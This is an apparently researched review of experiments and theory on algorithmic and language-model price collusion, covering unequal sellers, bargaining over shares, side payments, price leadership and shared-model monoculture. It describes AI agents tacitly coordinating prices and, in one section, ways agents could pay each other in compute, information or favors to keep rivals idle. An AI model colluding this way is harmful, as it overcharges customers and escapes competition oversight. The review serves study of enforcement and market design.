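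Since 2001, petrol stations in Western Australia have had to change their prices once a day, all at the same time, so that drivers can compare them. Conjeaud and colleagues cite studies that found higher prices and tacit collusion under this rule. They suggest that online platforms could make collusion harder by showing sellers average past prices instead of their competitors' current ones.

### Unequal exploration

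Q-learning agents explore by occasionally choosing a price at random. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) studied pairs of agents without memory that explored at different rates. When only one agent explored, both ended up preferring the competitive price. The exploring agent then earned less than it would have under competition, because its random prices reduced its own profit and benefited its rival.

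When both agents explored moderately, they could alternate between phases of high and low prices. A large difference in their exploration rates made this less likely. In simulations of a simpler game where agents could only cooperate or defect, the agent that explored more learned sooner that it could exploit its rival's cooperation. It could then defect for a while before the rival adapted.

A firm that anticipates this has a reason to make its agent explore more than its rival's. If both firms do so, the inequality disappears, but both agents explore more than is best for the firms' joint profit. Conjeaud proves that firms that choose exploration rates this way always end up with some collusion. But these agents have no memory, and Conjeaud and colleagues found that this kind of collusion depends on simultaneous updates.

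Unequal settings can also raise joint profits. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) tested every possible pairing of 1,000 combinations of learning speed, exploration rate and discount factor, using Q-learning agents that remembered their rival's last price. In every pair where no change of settings could make one agent better off without hurting the other, the two agents had different settings. Typically, one learned fast, explored often and gave future profits a lot of weight, while the other learned slowly, explored little and gave future profits little weight. The slow learner earned more, partly by exploiting its partner's random prices.

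Firms that choose their software separately would not stay with such a pair, because at least one of them could do better by changing its own agent's settings. The only combination neither firm wanted to change was an equal one, with prices slightly above the competitive level. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that highly collusive pairs would require someone to choose both agents' settings together. A platform that supplies pricing software to competing sellers could do that.

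### A language model and a Q-learning agent

Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient DeepSeek-R1 agent with a Q-learning agent that had the same discount factor. They first trained the Q-learning agent against another Q-learning agent until its strategy stopped changing. They then let it keep learning in half of the 20 runs and froze what it had learned in the other half.

The two agents' prices did not converge within 1,000 rounds. The language model tried to hold its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning agent kept changing its price, and the language model cut its price in response. The final price was 2 percent above the competitive level when the Q-learning agent was frozen and 8 percent above when it kept learning. These figures are the lower of the two sellers' prices in the last round, so they may understate the average price customers paid.

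Keppo and colleagues conclude that the two learning methods are incompatible because a Q-learning agent cannot interpret a language model's attempts to signal cooperation. But the agents had also not trained together. In the experiments of Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, even two Q-learning agents usually failed to collude if they had trained separately and neither adapted. The frozen agent may therefore have failed to cooperate because its partner was unfamiliar, rather than because the partner used a different learning method. Testing two Q-learning agents from separate training runs in the same market would help distinguish these explanations.

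The agent that kept learning had only 1,000 periods, far fewer than Q-learning agents typically need to learn to collude. The convergence test also required nearly equal prices, which would exclude some of the collusive arrangements that Calvano and colleagues observed. The experiment shows that this mixture does not quickly collude at a stable common price, but it provides little evidence about mixtures that run for longer.

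### Petrol stations with and without pricing software

German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how adopting the software affected the stations' margins. Brown and MacKay report that, where two stations competed, the study found an effect on prices only if both had adopted it.

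Keppo and colleagues take this as a sign that algorithms may need to be similar to coordinate. The comparison cannot establish that, because pairs with one adopter differ from pairs with two in how many stations use software as well as in how equal the stations are. Studying pairs in which both stations use software, but of different kinds, would test similarity better.

The German result also does not fit the prediction that a single fast seller will raise everyone's prices. Brown and MacKay suggest that the cause may have been collusion, or that both stations had committed to pricing rules. They find more support for the prediction in a 2025 study by Byrne and colleagues of another petrol market, where a legal settlement left one retailer unable to quickly observe and react to its rivals' prices, and the resulting inequality in speed raised prices.

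## How unequal agents divide the gains

Two identical charger shops can settle on a price of 20 and half the customers each without discussing it, because no other arrangement stands out. Unequal sellers have no such obvious choice, because several divisions look reasonable and favor different sellers. A seller that expects too little may prefer to compete. The condition for collusion rules out some divisions but usually leaves a range of workable ones.

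### Four rules for one pair of sellers

Suppose two agents make the same product and choose quantities. The price is 91 minus the total quantity, and a unit costs one agent 10 and the other 28. If they compete, they produce 33 and 15 units, the price is 43, and they earn 1,089 and 225. If they collude, they disagree about the price as well as the shares, because the low-cost agent would charge 50.5 if it were the only seller and the high-cost agent would charge 59.5. Their joint profit is highest, at 1,640, when the low-cost agent produces everything, but then the other agent earns nothing.

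Bargaining theory offers several rules for such cases. Let π₁ and π₂ be the agents' profits from colluding, d₁ and d₂ the profits they expect if they fail to agree, and m₁ and m₂ what each would earn as a monopolist. An equal split gives both the same profit, so π₁ = π₂. Equal relative gains, a rule that Roth and Malouf proposed in 1979, multiplies both disagreement profits by the same factor, so π₁/d₁ = π₂/d₂. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution of 1975 also takes account of what each agent could hope for. It moves both the same fraction of the way from disagreement profit to monopoly profit:

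**(π₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (π₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂).**

The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two gains, (π₁ − d₁)(π₂ − d₂). All four rules assume that the agents pick quantities at which neither could earn more without the other earning less.

The predictions depend on whether disagreement means ordinary competition or the worst a rival can do. In the second case, if no agent can make more than 45 units, the low-cost agent can still earn at least 324 and the high-cost agent at least 81.

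| Outcome | Low-cost agent's profit | High-cost agent's profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,089 | 225 | 43 |
| Equal split | 610 | 610 | 57 |
| Equal relative gains over competition | 1,206 | 249 | 54 |
| Equal relative gains over the worst case | 1,144 | 286 | 54 |
| Nash bargaining from competition | 1,168 | 272 | 54 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky from competition | 1,136 | 291 | 54 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky from the worst case | 863 | 454 | 56 |

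The low-cost agent would reject an equal split, which pays it little more than half of what it earns by competing. It would also reject the rule in the last row. The remaining four rules leave both agents better off than competition does. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) describes the Nash solution as reacting more strongly to one side's bargaining advantage than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and here the Nash solution gives the low-cost agent 32 more. But the price is about 54 under all four rules, so whether the agents agree matters a lot to customers, while how they divide the profit hardly affects them.

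### What Q-learning agents settle on

Martin and colleagues had pairs of Q-learning agents find their own division in seven markets of this kind. Both agents had a unit cost of 19 in the first market. In each later market, one agent's cost was 3 lower and the other's 3 higher, until they reached 1 and 37. This widened the gap while keeping the average cost at 19 and the total that competing sellers would produce at 48 units. The agents remembered only the previous round's quantities, had a discount factor of 0.95, and could neither communicate nor pay each other. Each of the 1,000 simulations per market ran until neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

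The rule that both agents make equal relative gains over their worst case described the profits best. Its predictions of total profit were typically off by about 26, on totals of roughly 1,275 to 1,800. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from competition was off by 29, ordinary competition by 89 and an equal split by 382. In a plot of the two agents' profits, the simulated pairs also lie close to the division this rule predicts.

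The evidence for that exact rule is weaker than the evidence against an equal split. With costs of 10 and 28, the two best-fitting rules differ by only 8 for one agent and 5 for the other. In a second set of markets, where only the high-cost agent's cost changed, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution predicted total profit better, with an error of 18 compared with 40. The agents' gains are also equal only when measured from the worst case. Measured from competition, the rule gives the low-cost agent in the example 5 percent more and the high-cost agent 27 percent more. Calvano and colleagues' price-setting agents also divided the gains in favor of the high-cost agent.

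Two checks suggest that the agents had learned to collude. First, agents without memory earned close to competitive profits. Second, the researchers calculated the most tempting deviation for each trained agent, and in more than 60 percent of simulations neither agent could gain from deviating. The low-cost agent could gain in about 15 percent.

Martin and colleagues conclude that unequal algorithms may be more likely to weaken competition than equal ones, contrary to the usual view in merger policy. This conclusion depends on comparing the agents' output with the output that would maximize their joint profit. That profit-maximizing output rises as the low-cost agent's costs fall.

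| | Costs 19 and 19 | Costs 1 and 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Output under competition | 48 | 48 |
| Output that maximizes joint profit | 36 | 45 |
| Agents' output | about 40 | slightly higher |
| Total profit under competition | 1,152 | 1,800 |
| Highest possible joint profit | 1,296 | 2,025 |
| Agents' total profit | about 1,275 | about 1,800 |
| Collusion index | 85% | about 0% |

The equal agents produced more than a monopolist would have, and the most unequal agents produced less, so by that measure the unequal agents were less competitive. But relative to the competitive level, the most unequal agents restricted output slightly less than the equal agents did, and together they gained nothing from it. Martin and colleagues report that, at every level of inequality, both agents earned more than they would have by competing. That cannot be true of both agents at a total of 1,800.

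Part of the reason is that the most unequal pair has little to gain without payments between them. If neither agent earns less than it would under competition, together they can earn at most about 1,910. With equal relative gains over the worst case, the low-cost agent would earn 1,751, slightly less than the 1,764 it earns by competing. Customers still pay close to 50, compared with 43 under competition, so inequality removes most of the agents' gain but leaves most of the overcharge.

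### People with unequal costs

In *Collusion and Bargaining in Asymmetric Cournot Duopoly* (Fischer and Normann, 2019), people with unequal costs chose how much to produce in a similar market. Without communication, they failed to collude, producing about what competing sellers would. When they could communicate, the high-cost sellers gained at the expense of the low-cost ones, and no bargaining rule predicted the outcomes satisfactorily.

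An earlier version of the study, included in Fischer's *Essays on Repeated Strategic Interactions and the Organization of Multinational Firms* (2017), found that communication raised joint profits but nearly all of the increase went to the high-cost seller. An equal split was the only rule that predicted the results well. The participants may have cared about fairness in a way that Q-learning agents cannot. Low-cost sellers also earned more if they had won that position in a contest than if they had received it at random.

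Unequal payoffs also made people less cooperative in a simpler setting. In *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud, 2007), pairs with equal or unequal payoffs played 40 rounds of a game in which both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting. In the unequal pairs, the player with the lower payoffs was more likely to defect after both had cooperated, while the other more often tried to start cooperation.

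The contrast with Martin and colleagues may arise because algorithms collude more than people in general, rather than because they handle inequality better. Werner (2025) compared algorithms and people in the same market and found that replacing human sellers with algorithms can make it more collusive. Q-learning agents also practice with one partner far longer than any laboratory participant could. In a setting where each firm knew the other's costs, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang found that low-cost firms might not choose such agents.

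### Paying the weaker seller to stay idle

If the agents can make side payments, the low-cost agent can produce everything and pay its rival to stay out. With costs of 10 and 28, their total profit rises to 1,640. If the low-cost agent kept 1,252 and paid its rival 388, each would earn more than under any of the four workable rules in the first table. Customers would pay 50.5, which is less than the 54 they pay when both colluding agents produce, but more than the competitive price.

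Payments can also make collusion easier to sustain. In the translation market with costs of 0 and 1, the low-cost agent earns 25 an hour by serving everyone at a price of 5. Suppose it pays its rival T an hour. In Miklós-Thal's model, both sellers first post prices, customers then buy from the cheaper one, and a seller that has made sales then decides whether to pay. Under the harshest credible punishment, a seller that deviates earns nothing from then on.

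The low-cost agent can cheat by keeping the payment. It would have 25 once instead of 25 − T every hour, so it pays only if (25 − T)/(1 − δ) ≥ 25, or T ≤ 25δ. The high-cost agent can cheat by undercutting. It would earn 20 once, because each translation costs it 1 euro, and would lose that hour's payment as well as all later ones. It stays idle only if T/(1 − δ) ≥ 20, or T ≥ 20(1 − δ). A payment that satisfies both conditions exists if 20(1 − δ) ≤ 25δ, which gives

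**δ ≥ 20/45 = 0.44.**

Two equal sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion. If the rival's cost is 2, undercutting earns it only 15, and the critical discount factor falls to 15/40 = 0.375. Both thresholds match Miklós-Thal's general formula. Inequality makes collusion easier to sustain here because the high-cost agent benefits from its partner's low costs while it colludes but bears its own high costs if it deviates.

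This result needs both the payments and the harsh punishment. The table keeps the price at 5 and compares it with the alternatives.

| High-cost agent's cost | Payments, harshest punishment | Same, low-cost agent no worse off than under competition | Payments, grim trigger | No payments, grim trigger, best shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
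| 2 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Under the grim trigger, inequality still makes collusion harder. Miklós-Thal notes that it has two opposing effects, since it weakens the rival's temptation to cheat but strengthens the low-cost agent's position under competition. The second effect is larger here. Payments still make collusion easier, since every figure for unequal agents is lower in the fourth column than in the fifth. With the harshest punishment, inequality makes collusion easier until the cost gap is so large that the low-cost agent would rather compete than pay enough to keep its rival idle.

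The timing of the payment also matters. Suppose the rival's cost is 1 and the low-cost agent pays at the start of each hour. The rival could take the money and then undercut, so it needs a larger payment. If the low-cost agent must still earn at least its competitive profit of 9, the critical discount factor rises from 0.44 to 0.56. An escrow service could hold the payment and release it only if the rival had sold nothing. Neither agent could then keep money it owed, and the critical discount factor would be 0.20.

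Real cartels have used such payments despite the legal risk. According to Miklós-Thal, firms in the worldwide lysine cartel that sold more than their allotted share had to compensate the others by buying from them. Dairies that rigged bids for school milk in Florida paid other members not to bid. In the New York trash haulers' cartel, an undercover detective posing as an executive paid more than $790,000 in dues and compensation to other haulers.

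Payments can also help sellers collude when they do not know each other's costs. The seller that reports the lowest cost can serve the market and pay the others, which gives a high-cost seller a reason to report truthfully. Miklós-Thal cites work by Athey and Bagwell in which sellers cannot pay each other, and a seller that reports high costs today instead receives a larger market share later.

### Trading markets, turns and technology

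Sellers that cannot pay each other can sometimes trade markets instead. If each is better at making a different product, each can leave the other product to its rival. Lin and colleagues tested this with pairs of identical language models. One agent could make product A for 40 and product B for 50, and the other had the reverse costs. In each of 50 rounds, the agents chose how much of each product to make after seeing their own results and market prices from up to 15 past rounds. They could not communicate and did not know each other's profits.

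In a typical run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each agent ended up as the only producer of one product. Customers' benefit, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, was 73 percent of its competitive level. Full collusion would have reduced it to 67 percent. GPT-4.1 agents also divided the products when the costs were 49 and 50.

Such a division would be easy to sustain in theory. Under full collusion, each agent earns 1,800 a round, compared with about 1,444 under competition. An agent that re-enters the other product's market earns only 200 extra, because its costs there are higher. The critical discount factor under the grim trigger is 200/(200 + 356) = 0.36. It would be 0.64 with costs of 49 and 50, and 0.69 with equal costs. Neither agent has to pay the other, because both gain the same amount from colluding.

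The experiment provides weaker evidence about why the agents stayed apart. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents feared retaliation, and one GPT-4.1 agent did write that it should watch for its competitor's return. But specializing in the cheaper product makes sense even without collusion, and the prompt suggested that making little or none of a product might be justified when its costs are high. A Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent considered returning to a market it had left. Several of the six models tested divided the products, but only a few also restricted output at customers' expense. The experimenters did not force an agent to re-enter a market, which would have shown whether the other agent punished it.

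Unequal sellers of a single product can take turns serving the market. In an example from Miklós-Thal, a low-cost and a high-cost seller alternate periods, each serving the whole market at its own preferred price. Neither has to compromise on price, so both can earn more than they would from a constant split of the market. The arrangement requires a discount factor of at least 0.62, because the idle seller must wait a period for its profit. Martin and colleagues cite a study which found that members of a Canadian gasoline cartel instead shifted profit to one another by adjusting how long each waited to change its price.

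A low-cost seller can also reduce the inequality by licensing its technology to the other seller. *Technology licensing and Collusion* (Sen, Minocha and Dutta, 2023) studies two firms that choose quantities and use the grim trigger. After licensing, the critical discount factor is 9/17, or about 0.53, whether the weaker firm pays a fixed fee, a royalty per unit or both. A royalty raises the weaker firm's effective cost, but the money goes to the other firm, so the cartel can still produce the monopoly output at the lower cost.

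Without a license, the critical discount factor also starts at 0.53 for equal firms. It rises as the cost gap grows, then falls below 0.53 when the gap is large. This pattern depends on the weaker firm's incentive to deviate. A slightly weaker firm gets a smaller share of the cartel's output but can still gain a lot by deviating, while a much weaker firm gains little. Licensing therefore makes collusion easier between firms with similar costs and harder between very unequal ones.

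Among price-setting firms, by contrast, licensing makes collusion easier, according to a 1996 model that Sen and colleagues cite. Once both firms have the same low cost, competition leaves them no profit, so each has more to lose if collusion breaks down. In the translation market, a license would lower the critical discount factor under the grim trigger from 0.61 to 0.50 if the rival's cost is 1, and from 0.86 to 0.50 if it is 3.

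### What AI agents could give each other

An agent with access to a payment account could pay its rival directly or hire it at an inflated price, much as the lysine producers bought from one another. Agents without spending authority would have to compensate their rivals in kind, and how well this works depends on how much the rival values what it receives. Suppose a transfer costs the low-cost translation agent T but is worth vT to its rival. With the harshest punishment and a rival cost of 1, the critical discount factor becomes 20/(20 + 25v).

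If a transfer is worth half its cost (v = 0.5), the requirement is 0.62. Splitting the customers evenly requires only 0.50, so the agents would do better with an even split. A transfer has to be worth at least 80 percent of its cost to improve on an even split. If it is worth twice its cost, the requirement drops to 0.29.

Spare compute could easily be worth more to the recipient than to the giver, for example if the giver's servers sit idle at night while the recipient has reached its rate limit. But the extra compute may also let the recipient serve more customers if it deviates, which makes deviating more tempting. The giver could prevent this by lending compute only for tasks outside the market the two share.

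Copying information takes almost no resources, so one agent can readily use it to compensate another, even if the recipient gains only modestly from it. But the giver cannot take it back. An agent that receives a better prompt or a trained model has its full compensation up front and can use it to compete. A steady supply of fresh information, such as daily demand forecasts, gives the recipient more reason to keep colluding because the giver can stop sending it.

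Agents can also compensate each other with favors on later tasks, for instance by not bidding for a job or by passing on part of the work. They can do this only if they meet again and recognize each other. An agent that starts each task with no memory of the last one cannot track the favors it owes unless its operator does so or it can read a shared log. The agent receiving a favor must also value it. An agent instructed to pursue only profit from its own sales has no reason to accept compute for a different task in return for staying idle.

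Neither Martin and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues gave their agents a way to pay each other. Allowing payments in the quantity markets with unequal costs would test whether learning agents discover side payments. If they did, the high-cost agent would stop producing but still earn a profit.

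## Leaders and followers among language models

Agents that cannot talk to or pay each other can still settle on a high price if one of them posts it and the others take it as their reference, which economists call price leadership. Lee traces the idea to Markham, who in 1951 distinguished leaders that dominate their market from leaders whose price only serves as a signal to the others. In a 1983 model by d'Aspremont and colleagues, a group of leaders sets the price and the remaining sellers accept it. Those sellers do better than the leaders because, like the outsiders in Bos and Harrington's partial cartels, they do not have to restrict their output. Rotemberg and Saloner showed in 1990 that sellers with different information may voluntarily adopt price leadership to sustain collusion.

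In Lee's four-seller market, each seller earns 0.201 at the monopoly price of 2.05 and 0.082 under competition. If one seller leads by charging 2.05 and the other three follow at 1.95, the leader earns 0.157 and each follower earns 0.212. The leader gets less than an equal share, but still almost twice its competitive profit. If the followers always stay ten cents below it, the leader also has no reason to lower its price, because its most profitable price is then about 2.11.

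Followers still have an incentive to deviate when there is a leader. A follower charging 1.95 could earn about 0.32 for one period by cutting its price to 1.57. A leader can help agents find an arrangement, but it lasts only if the followers expect retaliation or do not look for a more profitable price.

### A larger model and a smaller one

Keppo and colleagues tested whether a difference in model size prevents collusion. They paired their patient 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 agent with an equally patient 14-billion-parameter version. Over ten runs, the average price was 21 percent above the competitive level, compared with 22 percent for two large models. Assuming both agents charged the average price, the collusion index was about 87 percent for the unequal pair and 91 percent for the two large models. But the unequal pair took 458 rounds to settle, while two large models took 195.

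Keppo and colleagues conclude that the larger model leads and the smaller one follows, and that this stabilizes collusion. They base this on one run. In its first 344 rounds, the larger model charged 1.82 on average and changed its price 48 times, while the smaller one charged 1.89 and changed its price 83 times. The larger model's explanations also mentioned avoiding a price war 97 times.

The end of the same run fits that account less well. The smaller model settled near 1.80, and the larger one then undercut it slightly, at 1.75, explaining that this would win it customers without starting a price war. At those prices, the larger model earns about 0.34 per round and the smaller one 0.30. In the theory of price leadership, the leader holds the higher price and the followers profit from it, so by that standard the smaller model ended up as the leader.

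The experiment also did not pair two small models, so the delay in settling could come from the smaller model itself rather than from the difference in size.

The two models probably did not differ much in capability. One has a little over twice as many parameters as the other, but both learned to reason from the outputs of the same larger DeepSeek model, so they probably behave alike in many ways. Setting a price in this market may also be easy enough for both to do well. When the larger model was a monopolist and had the demand function, it came within 5 percent of the best price in 48 of 50 trials. Keppo and colleagues describe such tests only for the larger model. The same tests on the smaller one would show whether it was worse at pricing. Their result suggests that collusion can survive a moderate difference in size between closely related models, but it does not show that collusion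 would survive the gap between a frontier model and a weak one.

### Four models in one market

Lee also tested the Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models in shared markets. In four of the 11 market compositions, all four sellers ran the same model. Six compositions had two sellers running each of two models, and one had one seller running each of the four models. Lee ran each composition 20 times for 200 periods. The sellers saw everyone's prices for the last 20 periods as well as their own sales and profits, and wrote themselves a short plan each period.

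The table shows averages over the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if at most five of those periods had a price change. Customers' benefit is 0 at the monopoly price and 1 at the competitive price, so a negative value means customers did worse than under a monopoly.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average of the same models' uniform markets | Settled runs (of 20) | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
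| 4 Claude | 0.79 | | 19 | 0.21 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | | 19 | −0.19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | | 14 | 0.76 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | | 0 | −0.11 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 | −0.01 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 | 0.32 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 | 0.94 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 | 0.85 |
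| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.91 |

The average collusion index was 0.40 in the uniform markets and 0.31 in the mixed ones, a difference that is not statistically significant. But the index in mixed markets ranged from −0.11 to 0.92, depending on which models they contained.

Lee attributes much of this range to the models' opening prices and to when they stop changing them. Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 in every run, and Claude at exactly 2.50. DeepSeek opened at 2.74 on average and GPT at 1.87, but both varied widely. Most sellers therefore started above the monopoly price and then followed each other down. After about 30 periods, Gemini changed its price in only 8 percent of periods and Claude in only 3 percent, and the market stayed near whatever price it had reached.

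Prices started higher in markets with two Gemini sellers and usually stopped falling at a higher level. When two DeepSeek sellers competed alongside two Gemini sellers, the DeepSeek sellers' own index was 0.87, compared with 0.24 in a market with only DeepSeek sellers. Claude started lower than Gemini, and DeepSeek pulled its prices down further before Claude stopped adjusting them. Gemini led these markets only in the sense that it started and stopped at the highest prices, since it did not choose a price and defend it.

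GPT kept moving its price a little toward its rivals' prices each period, its rivals responded, and the market kept drifting. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without. Mixing models did not itself prevent markets from settling. Without GPT, 50 of 60 mixed runs settled, about as many as the 52 of 60 uniform ones.

The market with one seller from each model had an index of only 0.02, but this may be because it included a GPT seller rather than because enough variety prevents collusion. The three other mixed markets with GPT had an average index of 0.07. Among the markets without GPT, the mixed ones averaged 0.66 and the uniform ones 0.58. A market with one Gemini, one Claude and two DeepSeek sellers would help separate the two explanations.

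Customers gained more from mixing models than the collusion index indicates. Their benefit averaged 0.17 in the uniform markets and 0.55 in the mixed ones. The index does not reflect most of this difference because it is also low when sellers overprice, as the four GPT sellers did. Two GPT sellers paired with two Claude or DeepSeek sellers charged far less. Without the GPT markets, the averages are 0.26 for uniform markets and 0.33 for mixed ones. Some of the benefit also came from runs in which prices fell below cost, which real sellers could not sustain. Mixing protected customers mainly from GPT's tendency to overprice and only slightly from collusion.

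The evidence for the individual mixing effects is weak. Lee compared seven mixed markets with their uniform counterparts. Seven independent tests at the 5 percent level would have about a 30 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. After correction for multiple testing, none of the seven effects is significant on the main test, though the effect in the market with all four models remains just significant on a second test (p = 0.049). The effect for Gemini with GPT changed from −0.30 in the first ten runs to +0.43 in the ten runs from the following day.

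### Followers collect more than the leader

The models that caused the high prices profited less from them than other models did. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The six-cent difference was enough to give DeepSeek an index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. In the 20 runs Gemini shared with Claude, the two earned about the same in 14, and Claude earned more in the other six.

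Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the market with all four, Claude (0.16) was slightly ahead of DeepSeek (0.12), followed by Gemini (0.09) and GPT (−0.29). Gemini raised prices the most but earned the least of the three models that gained from colluding. Lee points out that this complicates enforcement, because an authority that looks for the firm that led prices up would find one that gained relatively little, while the firm that gained the most may never have raised its price.

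This division matches the theory of price leadership, but it is unclear what kept the followers from cutting their prices further. After period 30, Gemini lowered its price in the period after a new undercut only 22 percent of the time, and Claude only 18 percent. If the sellers charged 1.85 and 1.79, one DeepSeek seller could have raised its profit from about 0.20 to 0.26 by cutting its price to 1.50. With such weak retaliation, a seller that calculated its payoffs would probably have made this cut.

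The DeepSeek agents may have been avoiding a price war, which more than half of their notes mentioned. They may also have stopped looking for a better price, like the agent in the information experiment that stayed at 1.60. Lee treats the notes as descriptions, not as evidence of what caused the agents' decisions. Forcing a follower to cut its price after the market had settled would show whether the leader actually retaliates. If it does not, replacing one follower with an agent that keeps experimenting could bring prices down.

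### When costs suggest the arrangement

In a different kind of market, pairing models from different vendors made little difference. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used the two-product market from Lin and colleagues, in which each seller can make one product more cheaply than its rival. They ran every possible pair of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash 15 times, and scored each run from 0 to 4 according to how far the sellers divided the products between them, compared with what competing sellers would do.

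| Pair | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |

Pairs from different vendors averaged 3.22, and pairs of the same model averaged 2.98. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that differences between vendors do not reliably disrupt collusion, and that agents do not collude more readily with copies of themselves. Scores varied widely between runs, so each average is uncertain by about half a point. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

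The choice of model may have mattered so little because each seller could make one product more cheaply than the other. Each could do its part in the arrangement by making more of that product, without a leader or a common price. In Lee's market, all sellers had the same cost, so only the models' own tendencies favored a particular price. The scores also measure how far the sellers specialized, not what customers paid. As in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, some specialization would make sense even without collusion.

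Enforcement worked about equally well on both kinds of pair. In another set of runs, a program monitored the market and warned sellers that divided the products. If they continued, it fined them at least 35 percent of a round's profit. The average score fell to 1.84 for pairs of the same model and 1.80 for mixed pairs. Adding a rule against collusion to the agents' prompts had almost no effect overall.

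*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied auctions in which both buyers and sellers name prices. When all the sellers ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1, they consistently priced above the competitive level. A mix of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers earned the highest total profit of any group, even though prices ended just below the competitive level. The sellers' asking prices differed more in the first third of the session, so they may have earned the extra profit then.

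### Sellers that share one model

Competing sellers may also buy their pricing advice from the same vendor. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two sellers that ask the same language model whether to charge a high or low price and always follow its advice. The vendor periodically retrains the model on the sellers' results, so the model comes to recommend whichever price earned more.

Suppose two sellers each earn 3 if both charge a high price and 2 if both charge a low one. If their prices differ, the seller with the high price earns 1.5 and the other earns 3.5. Each seller therefore earns more with the low price, whatever its rival charges. But the model learns from average results. Suppose it recommends each price half the time. If the two sellers' recommendations are unrelated, a high recommendation earns 2.25 on average and a low one 2.75, so retraining favors low prices. If the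 sellers get the same recommendation 90 percent of the time, a high one earns 2.85 and a low one 2.15, so retraining favors high prices. With these payoffs, retraining favors high prices when the recommendations agree more than two thirds of the time.

Cao and Hu prove a general version of this. They measure how closely the model's answers follow its underlying preference. Below a critical level, prices always become competitive in the long run. Above it, either high or low prices can last, depending on the model's initial preference. Firms may accidentally exceed this level when they set the model to give consistent answers. Less frequent retraining also makes collusion more likely if the model initially leans toward high prices, because chance is less likely to change that preference when each batch of results is larger.

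In this theory, matching recommendations sustain collusion without the threat of punishment. A seller advised to set a high price could earn 3.5 instead of 3 by ignoring the advice if its rival complied. Collusion holds only because the sellers trust the advice, an assumption Cao and Hu justify by the cost and inconvenience of overriding an automated system. An owner who occasionally tested lower prices might discover the gain.

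In *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, a revised version of the paper, Cao and Hu add that using different AI providers pushes the market toward competition, but how much this helps depends on how far the providers' models differ. The earlier version notes that providers train on overlapping texts, often teach smaller models to imitate leading ones, and reward models according to similar ideas of what a reasonable answer is.

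Lee's results support part of this account. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00, even though the model's settings allowed random variation, so copies of a model can give identical recommendations. But four copies of the DeepSeek model colluded only weakly, and the most collusive market mixed Gemini and Claude. Sharing a model was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for strong collusion. However, these agents learned from their own records within the market, whereas the theory concerns a vendor that retrains its model on many sellers' results.

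Copies of a model can also take on different roles. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five sellers all ran on GPT-4 but chose different quantities and ended up with different market shares. The leading firms' output cuts raised the price the most. Every seller earned at least its competitive profit, but some gained more than others.

### One model with two set-ups

A leader and a follower can also emerge when two agents run on the same model but receive different information. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini 3 Flash in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026). The two agents sold identical products, so the one with the lower price took every customer, and they split the customers equally if their prices tied. The monopoly price was 0.36, and prices up to about 0.13 counted as competitive.

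One agent saw the full price history and posted a single price each round. The other saw a summary of past results and assigned probabilities to several prices, and a program drew one of them. When both could see their rival's prices, the full-history agent charged 0.36 in each of the last 100 rounds. The summary agent matched that price in two thirds of those rounds, which got it half the customers, and charged one step less in the rest, which got it all of them. It earned 66 percent of the profit as a result. Together the two agents earned 98 percent of a monopolist's profit.

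When the summary agent could no longer see its rival's price, it learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. The full-history agent sometimes cut its price to win customers back, then raised it again. The average price fell to 0.26 but stayed well above the competitive level, and the summary agent earned 71 percent of the profit. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest".

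The agent with more information did not reliably lead or earn more. In another pair, both agents posted single prices, but one had the full history and the other had only a summary. The agent with the summary earned 86 percent of the profit when both could see their rival's price, but the agent with the full history earned 75 percent when rival prices were hidden. Each of these figures comes from a single run, so chance may have decided some of the leader and follower roles.

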